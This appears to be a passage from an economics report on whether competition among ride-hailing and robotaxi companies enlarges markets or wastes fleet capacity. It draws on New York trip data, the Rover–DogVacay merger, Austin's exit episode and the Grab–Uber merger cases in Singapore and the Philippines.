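A small company may also serve fewer neighbourhoods. Ghili and Kumar (2021), in *Spatial Distribution of Supply and the Role of Market Thickness*, attribute this to the time drivers spend waiting for a request and then driving to the rider. When an area has more drivers, each waits longer for a request but drives less to reach the rider. Short pickups attract drivers to busy areas, and every driver who avoids the suburbs makes pickups there longer for those who remain. The effect is stronger for a small company because its drivers are further apart everywhere.

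Trip records don't include people who wanted a ride and couldn't get one. Ghili and Kumar dealt with this gap by assuming that most people who travel somewhere also come back. If Lyft takes 100 people into Staten Island but only 70 out, while Uber takes about as many out as in, then many of Lyft's customers probably faced a long wait or a high fare when they wanted to go home.

Ghili and Kumar applied this test to Uber, Lyft and Via, a smaller company, from July 2017 to December 2019. All three were harder to get in quiet areas than in busy ones, and the gap was wider for the smaller companies. Ghili and Kumar had reported in a 2020 version of the paper that Lyft's pattern came to resemble Uber's as Lyft grew. They estimated that a company needed 3.29–3.64 million rides a month in New York before its size stopped affecting which areas it served well. Lyft reached that size around mid-2018.

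Lyft had a quarter of the 15 million rides, or about 3.8 million, which put it just above the threshold when Rosaia collected the app data. By then, Lyft had grown enough to lose most of its bias towards busy areas, but running separate networks still wasted a lot of driving.

A robotaxi company can send cars to the suburbs, which should reduce the problem. But it pays for long pickups, so it won't want to spread its cars completely evenly. *Spatial Distribution of Access to Service*, the version published in Management Science, predicts the same for ride-hailing companies that use fares and pay to influence where drivers go. The New York threshold doesn't apply directly elsewhere, but several small robotaxi fleets could easily end up competing for the same central districts while none serve the suburbs.

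### How many extra cars a split requires

Other researchers have estimated how many more cars a city needs when several companies divide its trips. They start with a record of taxi trips and link two trips if one car could finish the first and reach the start of the second in time. The smallest number of chains that covers every trip is the smallest possible fleet. With several companies, each chain can include only one company's trips, so the city needs more cars.

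Wang and colleagues summarise two studies of how many more cars are needed when companies split the riders. Vazifeh and colleagues (2018) found that serving New York's taxi trips took 4–6% more cars with two companies than with one, and 6–10% more with three. Kondor and colleagues (2022) found that in five cities, each additional company increased the fleet needed by 2.5% to 67%, depending on factors such as trip density, traffic speed and the companies' market shares.

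The New York figures are low compared with the 15% of drivers' hours in Rosaia's draft. This may be because the simulations use a complete record of trips and can send each car where it is most useful, while real drivers make their own decisions without knowing who will request a ride next. A robotaxi company is in between, since it controls its cars but can't foresee every request. The top of Kondor's range is a better guide to the possible losses in places with few trips.

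Wang and colleagues also studied shared rides in Manhattan, using actual trips on Uber, Lyft and Via. Letting passengers share rides across companies would increase the driving time that sharing saves by 13.3%. That increase equals 5% of all the hours the companies' vehicles drove. The estimate counts all possible matches, including ones passengers might decline. The gain was larger when demand was lower and when the companies were closer in size.

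The pattern of trips partly determines whether the cost of splitting riders disappears as a market grows. In *The Price of Fragmentation in Mobility-on-Demand Services* (2017), Séjourné, Samaranayake and Banerjee studied the cost of moving empty cars to where riders need them. They assumed that each company has its own fleet, which they thought likely for self-driving cars.

Suppose 100 people an hour travel from the north of a city to the south, and another 100 travel the other way. A single company needs no empty trips, because every car that arrives can take someone back. Now suppose each rider picks one of two companies at random. One might get 53 riders going south and 47 going north, and the other the reverse. Each then has to move six empty cars, in opposite directions. On average, the two companies would make about 11 empty trips an hour between them. With four times as many riders,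 they would make about 23, or half as many per ride.

If 150 people travel south and only 50 travel north, even a single company has to send 100 cars back empty. Two companies that divide the riders at random might send back 55 and 45 empty cars, the same total, so splitting the riders adds almost no empty trips. Séjourné and colleagues found both patterns in New York taxi data, even in consecutive hours of the same day.

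Splitting riders between companies is much more wasteful when the companies' market shares differ from route to route. If a robotaxi company could drop people at an airport but not pick them up, its cars would always leave empty, while its rival sent in empty cars to collect passengers. This waste grows in proportion to the number of riders, so adding riders doesn't reduce the waste per ride. In the New York simulations, uneven shares made the waste from splitting 10 to 100 times higher once demand had grown. Whether robotaxi companies are allowed to serve the same places could therefore matter more than how many companies there are.

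### A real merger, in dog-sitting

The results above for joined networks all come from simulations. *Dog Eat Dog* (Farronato, Fong and Fradkin, 2024) studies a real case involving two American booking services for dog sitters. Rover, the largest, announced in March 2017 that it was buying DogVacay, its closest competitor. It closed DogVacay by early July and invited DogVacay's customers to move to Rover. Commissions didn't jump after the purchase, so a sudden fee increase can't explain the study's results.

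If people benefit enough from being on a larger network, a merger should increase bookings most where the two companies had divided the market evenly, and make little difference where one company already had almost everyone. Farronato and colleagues grouped zip codes by Rover's share of bookings in 2016. They matched each zip code to one with a similar number of active sitters where Rover had more than 80% of the market, then compared how bookings changed in the two after the merger.

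Rover's existing customers benefited. Their bookings rose by 26% in places where Rover had been smallest, and by about 17% where it had held 20–60% of the market. They booked more because they made more requests, not because each request was more likely to lead to a booking.

DogVacay's customers made at least 10% fewer bookings than Rover customers whose network had grown by the same amount, and the share of their requests that led to a booking was at least four percentage points lower. Many never moved to Rover.

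The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Total bookings didn't rise significantly even in zip codes where the companies had similar market shares, and new customers, who had no attachment to DogVacay, did no better with one service than with two.

A ride-hailing merger would probably go better than Rover's merger with DogVacay. Dog owners often return to the same sitter, so some of DogVacay's customers may have started booking directly, and others couldn't find their sitter on Rover. Farronato and colleagues point out that few riders care which driver arrives. A nearby car also matters more to someone who wants to leave in three minutes than a nearby sitter does to someone booking for next week.

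But Rosaia's simulation assumes that the merged company keeps both apps and riders can still choose between them. If Uber bought Lyft and closed its app, people who preferred Lyft would lose more than in the simulation. Robotaxi riders may have stronger preferences, because each company's cars are different, while the same car can serve both Uber and Lyft.

### Efficiency and the speed of growth

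New York was a mature ride-hailing market in 2019, and Rosaia's simulations keep the technology and the number of potential travellers fixed. A simulated merger can therefore change fares and waiting times, but it can't slow research or delay a launch in another city. The fleet simulations also fix the number of trips. Farronato and colleagues observed real customers, but for less than a year after the merger and in a business that didn't depend on developing technology as difficult as a driving system. None of these studies measures innovation or how competition affects the growth of a young market.

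Rosaia's figures still allow a rough estimate of how much competition would have to speed up growth to outweigh the waste. In the 2024 draft, riders gained about $4.1 billion a year from Uber and Lyft. If competition brought a service that valuable to a city one month sooner, riders would gain about $340 million, nearly twice the $176 million that market power and separate networks cost in a year.

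This comparison overstates the case for competition in two ways. First, an earlier launch brings a one-time gain, while the waste recurs every year until someone combines the networks. Second, most cities that get robotaxis already have Uber or Lyft, so riders would gain only the extra value of a robotaxi over the ride they could have taken anyway. If that extra value were a tenth of the $4.1 billion, competition would have to bring the launch forward by about five months to make up for one year of waste.

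## The United States: whether rivalry enlarged ride-hailing

At the start of 2012, Uber's app mainly offered licensed limousines. That year two other San Francisco companies, Sidecar and Lyft, began letting people give rides in their own cars. Because these drivers had no taxi or limousine licence, the companies could recruit far more of them and offer cheaper rides, but regulators might have shut both companies down. Uber held back at first. In April 2013 Travis Kalanick, then its chief executive, announced that Uber would offer the same kind of rides wherever regulators were tolerating its rivals' services. California legalised such rides that September.

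This is probably the best American example of competition enlarging the ride market. Uber might have started using unlicensed drivers eventually, but unlike the newcomers, it had a limousine business to protect. Arrow made a similar argument about inventions. Sidecar gained little from being early and closed at the end of 2015. Its co-founder Sunil Paul blamed Uber's much greater funding, and Sidecar later sued Uber, accusing it of selling rides below cost to drive Sidecar out of the market.

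The effect of competition after 2013 is harder to identify, because apps, discounts and new drivers were all spreading at once. New York has the best records, since its taxi regulator collects trip counts from every company. But New York required Uber's drivers to hold a for-hire licence, so the change that Sidecar and Lyft forced on Uber elsewhere mattered less there.

### New York's trip counts

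Uber arrived in New York in 2011, followed by Via in 2013, Lyft in 2014 and Juno in 2016. For the table's earliest figures, *New York Taxis Are Still Dominating Uber* (Farber, 2016) gives Morgan Stanley's counts for April 2016 and the growth rates used to calculate the 2015 figures. The 2017 figures are approximate and come from the data analyst Todd Schneider, as reported in PYMNTS's *Uber And Lyft Gave 65 Percent More Rides Than Taxis In New York* and Viewing NYC's *Ride-Sharing Services Like Lyft and Via Now Have 65% More Pickups*. The last two rows are based on the regulator's data.

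| Period | Taxi rides a month | App rides a month |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 12.2 million | 2.1 million (Uber only) |
| April 2016 | 11.1 million | 5.5 million (Uber and Lyft) |
| December 2017 | about 9 million | about 15 million |
| January 2020 | about 7 million | 20.6 million |
| 2025, average | about 4 million | 20.3 million |

At first, Uber mostly took passengers from taxis. Schneider (2016), in *Taxi, Uber, and Lyft Usage in New York City*, found that Uber gave 70,000 more rides a day in January 2016 than a year before, while yellow taxis gave 60,000 fewer. But according to Schaller Consulting, app rides tripled after June 2015, a gain far larger than the fall in taxi rides. Taxis and apps together carried about two-thirds more rides in December 2017 than in April 2015.

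The number of competitors rose during those years, but most of the growth came from Uber. Its New York rides more than doubled in the year to April 2016, when Lyft had only 750,000 rides a month.

Juno had closed by January 2020, and Via ended its New York ride service in 2021. The city's app rides have barely grown since. *Testimony of Acting Commissioner Evan Hines* (Hines, 2026) puts the total for Uber and Lyft at 243 million in 2025, up 1.7% from the year before. The loss of two competitors is only one possible cause of the slow growth. New York also stopped issuing most new for-hire vehicle licences in August 2018, introduced minimum pay for app drivers and added surcharges to rides in Manhattan, and then the pandemic emptied the city's offices.

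### How two companies were left

Edison Trends (2018) estimated that Uber took about 60% of New Yorkers' spending on app rides in 2018 and Lyft 22%, which leaves 18% for Juno, Via and others. Juno had attracted drivers by taking a smaller commission, and Via specialised in shared rides. Neither came close to the 3.3 million rides a month that Ghili and Kumar estimated a company needed in New York before its size stopped limiting which areas it served well.

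Their closure made little difference to how Uber and Lyft split the market. Uber had 73% of spending on the two services in 2018. In late September 2024 it had 72% of their combined trips, according to Paithankar, Kockelman and Gurumurthy (2025), in *Ride-Hailing Fares and Demand Interactions*. By August 2025, Lyft's share was nearing 30%, AutoMarketplace (2025) reported.

Nationally, Lyft gained market share while the market was growing fastest. *An Uber-Lyft Duopoly Could Benefit Customers* (Rojc, 2017) cites estimates that Uber's share fell from over 80% to under 75%. *Tracking the Growth and Competition of U.S. Ride-Hailing Companies* (Brasuell, 2019) reports spending data that put Uber at 69% and Lyft at 29% in May 2019. Lyft's prospectus that year claimed a 39% share for Lyft, so the exact split depends on the source. Both companies were giving many more rides each year, as we should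 expect in an unsaturated market, but that growth doesn't tell us whether Uber alone would have reached the same total.

### What riders gained

Two studies of New York in 2016 estimate why people valued the apps. In *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy*, Lam and Liu (2017) collected Uber and Lyft prices and wait times about once a minute in 263 zones, and combined them with taxi records and data that drivers shared on 75,704 trips. They estimated how much money would compensate riders for losing both apps.

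Riders gained 72 cents for every dollar they spent. Shorter waits accounted for 56% of this gain and lower prices for only 8%. The rest came from more comfortable, luxurious or spacious cars. Riders gained 64 cents per dollar on trips starting in Manhattan and $1.14 to $1.44 in Queens, Brooklyn and the Bronx. They gained over four times as much per dollar during rush hours as at other times. People who kept using taxis gained 16 cents per dollar because fewer people were competing for cabs.

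Shapiro (2017), in *Density of Demand and the Benefit of Uber*, found the same geographic pattern with different data. Shapiro used taxi records and traffic cameras to estimate how long people waited for a cab, and collected Uber wait times from its app. Riders gained about 10 cents a ride from Uber in the densest parts of the city and over $1 in the least dense.

Lam and Liu estimate the benefit at $14 a trip, while Shapiro's estimate averages about 60 cents. Lam and Liu's typical rider would pay $3 to avoid a minute of waiting, or $180 an hour, which is one reason to doubt the higher figure. Rosaia estimated $55 an hour in the evening rush and much less late at night. Putting too high a value on time would inflate both the total gain and the share that comes from shorter waits. The lower figure also has a weakness, because Shapiro estimated demand from morning commuters, many of whom had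 good public transport. I trust the pattern across the city much more than either total.

New York's taxi rules help explain that pattern. The city allowed only about 13,600 yellow taxis, and most looked for passengers in Manhattan. In 2013 it created green taxis, which can't pick people up in central Manhattan, to serve everywhere else. But their ridership levelled off within about six months, even though more permits were available. Between 2015 and 2016, pickups by taxis and apps grew by about 5% a year in the central area and by over 40% outside it.

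Shapiro also simulated how many extra yellow taxis the city would need to match Uber's waiting times, and found that it would take 32,000 to replace about 21,400 Uber cars. In the densest areas, enough taxis could match Uber, so the limit on taxis seems to explain much of Uber's success there. In quieter areas, a driver looking for someone waving from the pavement can easily miss a customer two streets away, but an app can connect them.

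Lam and Liu tested the app's value differently, by simulating taxis that also had an app. This cut the gain from Uber and Lyft from 72 cents to 46. They attribute what remained mainly to flexible prices, which draw drivers to busy places. They seem to overstate the effect of flexible prices, because the simulated taxis were still limited in number and didn't include luxury cars.

Neither study isolates the effect of competition. Lam and Liu removed Uber and Lyft together, and Shapiro removed only Uber, which was then much bigger than Lyft. If New York had had a single app with just as many drivers, riders would presumably have kept most of the benefit of shorter waits. They might have paid more, but even in Rosaia's simulated merger, riders lose only about 2% of what they gained from the two companies.

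### Fare cuts and investors' money

Competition is more likely to have enlarged the market by lowering fares. Shapiro notes that Uber made two large fare cuts in New York. The first, in July 2014, brought its standard fares roughly level with taxi fares, and the second, in February 2016, made most Uber rides cheaper than a taxi. Lyft launched in New York the same month as the first cut. Uber was also cutting fares in other cities, so it may have planned that cut anyway, but the timing suggests that Lyft's launch influenced it.

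After the second fare cut, Uber's growth sped up outside central Manhattan, while inside it rides rose briefly and then stagnated. So if a rival causes a fare cut, we should expect rides to increase most where people have few other ways to travel.

Investors paid for part of these low fares, and Lyft's 2019 prospectus has enough data to estimate roughly how much. The average fare in the table is the total that riders paid, before tips, divided by the number of rides.

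| Year | Lyft rides | Net loss | Loss per ride | Average fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 163 million | $683 million | $4.20 | $11.70 |
| 2017 | 376 million | $688 million | $1.83 | $12.20 |
| 2018 | 619 million | $911 million | $1.47 | $13.00 |

To break even in 2016 on the same number of rides, Lyft would have needed fares 36% higher. If both Lyft and Uber had raised fares by that much, the market would have been about 17% smaller, assuming, as Rosaia does, that a 10% rise in all fares reduces rides by 6%. By 2018 the fare increase needed was only 11%, which would have reduced rides by about 6%.

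Investors' money therefore bought a noticeable number of rides, but it can't explain why Lyft's ridership nearly quadrupled in two years while the loss on each ride fell by two-thirds. The estimate could be too low if early discounts turned people into regular customers, or if bonuses shortened waits by attracting more drivers. Lyft also took some of its new riders from Uber, which had repeated scandals in 2017.

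It is also hard to tell how much of the discounting was due to rivalry. Uber and Lyft discounted rides partly to win riders from each other, but a single company with patient investors might also have sold rides at a loss to get people used to the app.

### Fares after the discounts

Both companies came under pressure to make a profit after they went public in 2019. Rakuten Intelligence, which tracked emailed receipts, found that the average price of a ride rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021. Drivers were still scarce after the pandemic in mid-2021, so the increase may not only reflect the companies making up for years of cheap rides.

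Lyft's later accounts are better evidence of what lasted. In 2024, its first profitable year, riders paid $16.1 billion for 828 million rides, or about $19.40 per ride. The average price was roughly 50% higher than in 2018, or 20% higher after inflation, yet riders took 34% more rides. The comparison probably understates the increase in car fares and overstates the growth in car rides, because Lyft's totals include cheap bicycle and scooter trips, which were a much smaller part of its business in 2018.

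Growth slowed sharply as fares rose, but most of the customers who had joined in the discount years were still riding or had been replaced by similar customers. On Rosaia's assumption, a 20% rise in real fares would reduce rides by about 10%, so other sources of growth must have more than offset that loss.

The pandemic makes it hard to be more precise. New York's app rides fell from 20.6 million in January 2020 to 4.3 million that April, and had recovered to only 11.9 million by January 2021. Some people changed where they worked and how often they went out, and might have taken fewer rides even at 2018 prices.

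Driver pay also rose in New York, where full-time app drivers earned a median of about $61 an hour before expenses in 2025, up from $46 in 2019. Hines attributes the rise to the city's pay rules. Some of the increase in New York fares therefore went to drivers and would have happened even if Uber and Lyft had never offered a discount.

Uber and Lyft kept competing after the discounts ended. Lyft's fares had risen above Uber's, and in 2023 Lyft cut them to match. Its rides grew by about 18% that year and its revenue by 8%. Companies in a two-company market evidently can still cut prices to compete, though we can't tell how many of Lyft's additional rides came from Uber.

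### Austin without Uber and Lyft

In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, rejected a proposal to let ride-hailing companies keep using their own background checks instead of the fingerprinting the city wanted. Uber and Lyft left within days and returned a year later, after the state overruled the city.

New companies moved in quickly after Uber and Lyft left Austin. According to Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* (2024), the most popular was RideAustin, a non-profit with $7 million from the local technology industry, followed by Fasten and Fare. Wingz, which mostly offered airport trips, expanded to the rest of the city, although its chief executive told the Texas Tribune (2016) that it had planned to launch in Austin before the two left.

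Austin soon had more ride-hailing companies than before, but probably far fewer rides. University researchers surveyed former Uber and Lyft users about six months after the two companies left. Fewer than half had switched to one of the new apps, and those who switched took half as many trips a month as before, Axios reports. If the people who switched had previously been average users, the new companies were carrying less than a quarter as many trips as the surveyed users had taken before.

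*Measuring the Impact of Disruption of Uber/Lyft in Austin, Texas*, a Texas A&M Transportation Institute study based on 1,840 responses, found that 45% of former users switched to a personal vehicle after Uber and Lyft left Austin, and only 3% switched to public transport. About 9% said they had bought a car because of the exit. People who switched to a personal vehicle were more likely to travel more often than before, so people didn't always stay at home when they lost an Uber ride.

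University of Michigan's *Evidence that Uber, Lyft reduce car ownership* (2017) describes an analysis of more than 1,200 people from the same project. The researchers asked how often people made one kind of trip they had used Uber or Lyft for. The average fell from 5.65 trips a month to 2.01. Robert Hampshire, who led the study, warned that its results don't apply to everyone in Austin, and people don't always remember accurately how often they travelled six months earlier.

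Trip records would be better evidence, but they cover only one side of the comparison. RideAustin, a local non-profit, released data on nearly 1.5 million rides from June 2016 to April 2017, which shows that it built a substantial service in under a year. Without similar records from Uber and Lyft for the months before they left, the data can't show how much of their business RideAustin replaced.

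Austin is a poor test of whether a second company enlarges the market, because its two large networks, Uber and Lyft, left at the same time. The companies that replaced them had to recruit and fingerprint drivers and persuade people to install unfamiliar apps, with much less money for discounts. They also divided the available drivers among themselves, so riders waited longer for pickups. It would have been a better test if Lyft had left and Uber had stayed.

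Austin shows that the number of companies is a bad predictor of how many rides people will take. Several small networks were a poor substitute for two big ones, at least in their first six months. The two big companies also recovered quickly after they returned in May 2017. Fare closed in Austin within weeks, Fasten followed in 2018, and RideAustin lasted until 2020.

### Comparing cities where Lyft arrived at different times

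A proper test would compare similar cities that got their second ride-hailing company at different times. Suppose that in one year, rides per resident rose by 60% in cities where Lyft joined Uber and by 45% in cities where Uber was still alone. The difference of 15 percentage points would estimate what Lyft added. The count should include taxi rides, because otherwise a passenger's switch from a taxi to Lyft would be counted as market growth.

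Lyft's choice of cities is the main difficulty. If it went first to places where demand was already taking off, it would get credit for growth it didn't cause. Researchers could check whether the two groups of cities had been growing at the same rate before Lyft arrived, or look for cities where a legal dispute had delayed Lyft's entry. They would also need Uber's and Lyft's trip counts for each city, which the companies rarely share.

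New York nearly offered a test in the other direction when Juno closed in November 2019, but the pandemic began four months later.

The closest study, Sadowsky's *Estimating the Impact of Ride-Hailing App Company Entry on Public Transportation Use*, measures public transport use rather than ride-hailing trips. It relies on Uber having reached most large American urban areas several months before Lyft. Public transport use generally rose right after the first company arrived, then fell most of the way back once the second did.

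One explanation is that people initially used Uber to get to and from stations, and that competition then made rides cheap or plentiful enough for them to use for the whole journey. If so, Lyft's arrival enlarged the ride market, partly by taking passengers from buses and trains. But Uber had also had several more months to grow by the time Lyft arrived, and might have started drawing people away from public transport without competition. The results also varied with the type of transport and the group of cities, so this is only weak evidence that a second company made the market bigger.

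## Southeast Asia: what followed when Uber left

Uber left Southeast Asia in March 2018, while Grab, its main rival there, stayed. The region is therefore a better test of what a second company adds than Austin, where both large companies left at once. Uber's exit left one large ride-hailing company in Singapore and the Philippines, but two in Indonesia, because Gojek was already strong there.

### A five-year contest

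Grab began in Malaysia in 2012 as an app for booking taxis, and Uber opened in Singapore the following year. Gojek started in Jakarta with motorcycle taxis, which can get through traffic that stops cars.

The market was growing fast and was far from saturated. The Edge Singapore reported a forecast that the region's ride-hailing sales would double between 2015 and 2017, to $5.1 billion, with all three companies competing for them. By 2018, about 35 million people took rides each month, according to Google's *Southeast Asia’s accelerating internet economy*. That was roughly a tenth of the region's internet users.

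The best record of the contest comes from the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS), which collected ride counts from the companies and estimated the count for one company that didn't provide its own. Its *Notice of Infringement Decision* (2018) gives each company's share of booked rides as a range, to protect commercial secrets. ComfortDelGro is Singapore's largest taxi company.

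| Quarter | Grab | Uber | ComfortDelGro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2013 | 0–10% | 0–10% | 90–100% |
| Early 2015 | 10–20% | 0–10% | 70–80% |
| Early 2016 | 20–30% | 10–20% | 50–60% |
| Early 2017 | 40–50% | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Early 2018 | 50–60% | 30–40% | 10–20% |

Those shares leave out taxis that people hailed on the street. With street hails included, Grab had 40–50% of rides after Uber left.

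With SoftBank's support, Uber and Grab signed and completed the sale on the same day. Grab got Uber's ride and food delivery businesses in eight countries in exchange for a 27.5% stake in Grab. It took over Uber's contracts, its data on riders and drivers, and some of its staff, but not its pricing and matching software.

Singapore doesn't require companies to report a merger in advance. CCCS had written to both companies on 9 March to explain the rules and its power to fine them, but they went ahead without asking for clearance. CCCS opened an investigation the day after the announcement, by which time Uber was telling its riders to download Grab's app.

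### Why the companies wanted the deal

Grab and Uber told CCCS that both were losing money every week and that one would eventually have had to leave. Uber planned to sell shares to the public in 2019 and expected a better return on its money elsewhere. It had already sold its Chinese business to Didi and combined its Russian one with Yandex's. If they were right, it was unfair to compare fares before and after the deal, because the earlier fares couldn't have lasted.

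Their other argument was about economies of density. Grab said a denser network would let it offer riders and drivers a better service.

### What the companies expected without a deal

CCCS answered the first argument with the companies' own documents. Uber's board discussed the sale between 13 and 18 March, and the presentation it received didn't list closing the business as an alternative. Uber conceded at a hearing that its board had never formally decided to leave "no matter what". Its Singapore staff had detailed plans for later in 2018, and in January Uber had started working with ComfortDelGro to compete with Grab.

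Grab's board had received a similar presentation on 2 March. It compared the funding that Grab would need until 2021 with and without the deal, and the no-deal plan assumed that Uber would keep competing. CCCS also pointed out that Grab was giving up more than a quarter of the company, which would have made little sense if Uber was about to leave anyway. It concluded that Uber would have stayed in Singapore until it found a partner or another buyer, though not necessarily for good.

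CCCS also used Grab's two funding plans to estimate how much the deal would raise fares. The real figures are secret, so the following example uses invented ones. Suppose Grab expects 100 million trips at an average fare of $12 before discounts. It needs $400 million of funding if Uber stays and $200 million if it buys Uber, and it spends all the money on discounts and driver bonuses. The subsidy falls from $4 a trip to $2, so the effective fare rises from $8 to $10, or 25%. With the real figures, CCCS estimated an average increase of 20–30% up to 2021. Grab's monthly projections of fares and costs gave a similar result for December 2021.

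CCCS's comparison of the two plans is a good answer to the claim that fares would have risen anyway. In the example, suppose the subsidy is $5 a trip at the time of the deal, making the effective fare $7. If Grab was going to cut the subsidy to $4 even with Uber still in the market, the resulting $1 fare increase appears in both plans and cancels out. Only the further $2 increase counts as an effect of the deal. CCCS therefore didn't have to decide what a sustainable fare would be.

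The size of the estimate is less convincing, for several reasons:

- A cut in driver bonuses doesn't directly make a ride more expensive. If half of the $2 came from bonuses, the rider's fare would rise by 12.5%, not 25%.
- A denser network would also reduce the funding Grab needed, because each driver could complete more trips. CCCS attributed the whole difference to higher prices, since the companies had never put a figure on their savings.
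- Managers who wanted the board to approve a deal had a reason to make the alternative look expensive.

CCCS thought its estimate was, if anything, too low, because it assumed Grab would have the same number of trips in both plans. Spreading the smaller budget over Uber's former riders as well would leave less for each trip. Nobody outside the case can judge how far these errors offset each other, because the published decision redacts the funding, trip and fare figures.

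The companies' economists tried to show that the merger wouldn't raise fares by much. They used a common test that multiplies the share of one company's lost customers who would go to the other company by the other company's profit margin. If 40% of the riders who leave Grab go to Uber, and Uber keeps 20% of each fare as profit, the result is 8%. A higher result means a merged company gains more by raising prices, because it keeps the profit on riders who switch between the two services.

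The test doesn't work when companies sell rides at a loss. If Uber loses 10% on each fare, the result is −4%, which seems to imply that the merged company would want fewer riders on the Uber side. The economists instead calculated the margins that would push the result above 10%, and said the companies were unlikely ever to earn that much. In the example, those margins would be 25%. CCCS replied that nobody knew the long-run margins, that the survey behind the first number was flawed, and that the test left out drivers, who would also have switched. CCCS gave more weight to what had happened since March.

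### Fares rose and the apps gave fewer rides

Effective fares in Singapore were up to 5% higher in April than in March, 5–10% higher in May, and 10–15% higher in June and July. Interim orders from CCCS had frozen Grab's base fares and limited its surge pricing since 13 April, so the increase came mainly from smaller discounts. Without those orders, fares might have risen more. Even so, the increase was well above the 4% in Rosaia's simulated merger in New York, perhaps because discounts had been deeper in Singapore.

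Some of that increase would probably have happened without the deal. Grab had been cutting discounts since before March, and CCCS didn't subtract the earlier trend from its 10–15% figure. It found that discounts fell more in the four months from the end of March to the end of July than in the previous three months, but the extra month explains part of the difference. CCCS also says the decline had become much steeper, which readers can't check because the amounts are confidential.

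Four months is also too short to show where fares would settle. Grab might have been testing how much riders would pay, or saving money to compete with the next entrant. The actual fares are strong evidence that Grab could raise prices after Uber left, but the longer projection is based almost entirely on Grab's plans.

The decision also includes ride figures, which are more relevant to growth. Grab's monthly rides rose by 30–40% between the first quarter and the period from May to July. If all of Uber's rides had moved to Grab, the increase would have been at least 50%, since Uber had at least 30% of booked rides before the sale and Grab had no more than 60%. The ranges imply that Grab provided 7–28% fewer rides after the sale than the two companies together had provided before it.

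Higher fares could explain a fall near the bottom of that range. If riders in Singapore responded to fares as Rosaia assumed for New York, an increase of 10–15% would reduce rides by 6–9%. Some riders also moved to taxis. ComfortDelGro's bookings grew, although taxi companies as a group had no increase comparable to Grab's. Total booked rides in Singapore may therefore have fallen by less than rides on the two apps, or not at all. But the merger didn't produce the quick jump in rides that we might expect if splitting riders between two apps had been holding the market back.

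### Contracts that kept rivals out

Higher fares should attract new companies, and several small ones did enter Singapore in 2018. Jugnoo, from India, gave up within months, partly because it couldn't recruit enough drivers.

Cars are very expensive in Singapore, so most ride-hailing drivers rent them. According to CCCS, 50–60% of private-hire rental cars belonged to Grab, Uber or companies with exclusive contracts with Grab. Grab also had exclusive deals with taxi companies, and the purchase agreement let it ask Uber not to sell its rental fleet, Lion City Rentals, to certain buyers. A new app could therefore attract riders and still have too few cars to serve them. New robotaxi companies could face the same problem if an established company had exclusive contracts for depots or vehicles.

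CCCS also rejected the companies' argument about density, because they hadn't shown that only a merger could produce a denser network. Grab could have recruited more drivers, and if drivers were free to use every app, any driver could serve any rider without a merger. Rosaia's simulations of New York later gave some support to this, since joining the two networks shortened waits by about as much when the companies stayed independent as when they merged. The density argument also conflicted with the companies' attempt to play down Grab's market share, in which they said there was no assurance that Uber's riders and drivers would move to Grab. The network would only get denser if they did.

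### Remedies and fines

CCCS's *Grab-Uber Merger* (2018), its summary of the decision, puts Grab's share of the market at around 80%. By September it was too late to bring Uber back, so CCCS tried to make it easier for another company to enter:

- Grab had to let its drivers work for other apps and end its exclusive deals with taxi companies.
- Uber had to accept any reasonable offer from a rival for Lion City Rentals or its cars, and couldn't sell them to Grab without permission.
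- Grab had to keep the pricing formula and commission rates it had used before the merger.

The pricing order still let Grab decide how many discounts and bonuses to offer. Fares had risen mostly because Grab's discounts had shrunk, so the order did little to bring them back down. It mainly stopped Grab from raising its base fares as well.

CCCS promised to lift the orders if an independent competitor reached 30% of rides for six months in a row. It instead lifted them in November 2020 because a new licensing law had made it illegal for any ride-hailing company to stop its drivers from working for others.

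Uber was fined S$6.58 million and Grab S$6.42 million, about S$13 million (US$10 million) in total. Uber's new stake in Grab was worth several billion dollars, and the two companies had agreed in advance how to divide any penalties. Fines this small are unlikely to deter a company that expects to gain so much from a merger.

Grab paid its fine and didn't contest the decision. Uber appealed and lost in December 2020, in a ruling that may matter more in the long run than the fines. According to CCCS (2021), the appeal board ruled that a regulator may reject a company's promises even if they would fully repair the harm, in order to deter other companies from merging first and negotiating later.

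A company that pays a departing rival with its own shares can also weaken competition between them in other markets. Uber still owned 13.1% of Grab in October 2026, when Taiwan's competition regulator blocked Grab from buying the local business of the food delivery company Foodpanda. The regulator thought Grab would have less reason to compete with Uber Eats, the other large delivery app in Taiwan (Ganglani, 2026, *Taiwan blocks Grab's $600 million foodpanda takeover over Uber ties*). Uber's chief executive had given up his seat on Grab's board in July to help the deal through.

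### The Philippines

The Philippine Competition Commission estimated Grab's market share at 93% after the sale and called the company a virtual monopoly. In August 2018 it allowed the deal on the condition that Grab kept its fares and service close to their earlier levels and didn't require drivers to work only through its app. Two months later it fined Grab and Uber a total of 16 million pesos for breaching its interim orders during the review.

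Grab then broke some of its promises. In 2019 the commission fined it 23.45 million pesos, about $460,000, for breaches that included overcharging, and ordered it to return 5.05 million pesos of that to riders. Because the commission had set a limit on fares, it could see when Grab exceeded it, whereas CCCS had to predict what Grab would do with its market power. But a fare above the limit doesn't prove that the merger caused the whole increase, because Manila was short of cars and fares would have risen at busy times even with two companies.

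Gojek tried to enter the Philippines, but the transport regulator turned it down in early 2019 because of limits on foreign ownership. Grab's remaining rivals in car rides were small.

### Regional growth since 2018

If Uber had been enlarging the market, we might expect growth to slow after it left. The yearly reports by Google and the Singaporean investment company Temasek, later joined by the consultancy Bain, give the longest series of estimates. The figures for 2015 and 2017 come from the forecast that The Edge Singapore reported. For 2018, *e-Conomy SEA 2018* (Sipahimalani, Anandan and colleagues, 2018) gives $8 billion for rides and food delivery together, and Google put food delivery at $2 billion. The last three figures come from Google's *e-Conomy SEA 2025* (2025).

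| Year | Sales of rides in six countries |
|---|---|
| 2015 | about $2.5 billion |
| 2017 | $5.1 billion |
| 2018 | about $6 billion |
| 2023 | $7.6 billion |
| 2024 | $9.6 billion |
| 2025 | $11.1 billion |

Growth appears to have slowed sharply. Sales rose by about 40% a year between 2015 and 2017, by less than 20% in 2018, and by about 9% a year from 2018 to 2025. The 2017 report forecast 2025 sales of $20.1 billion, nearly twice the actual figure.

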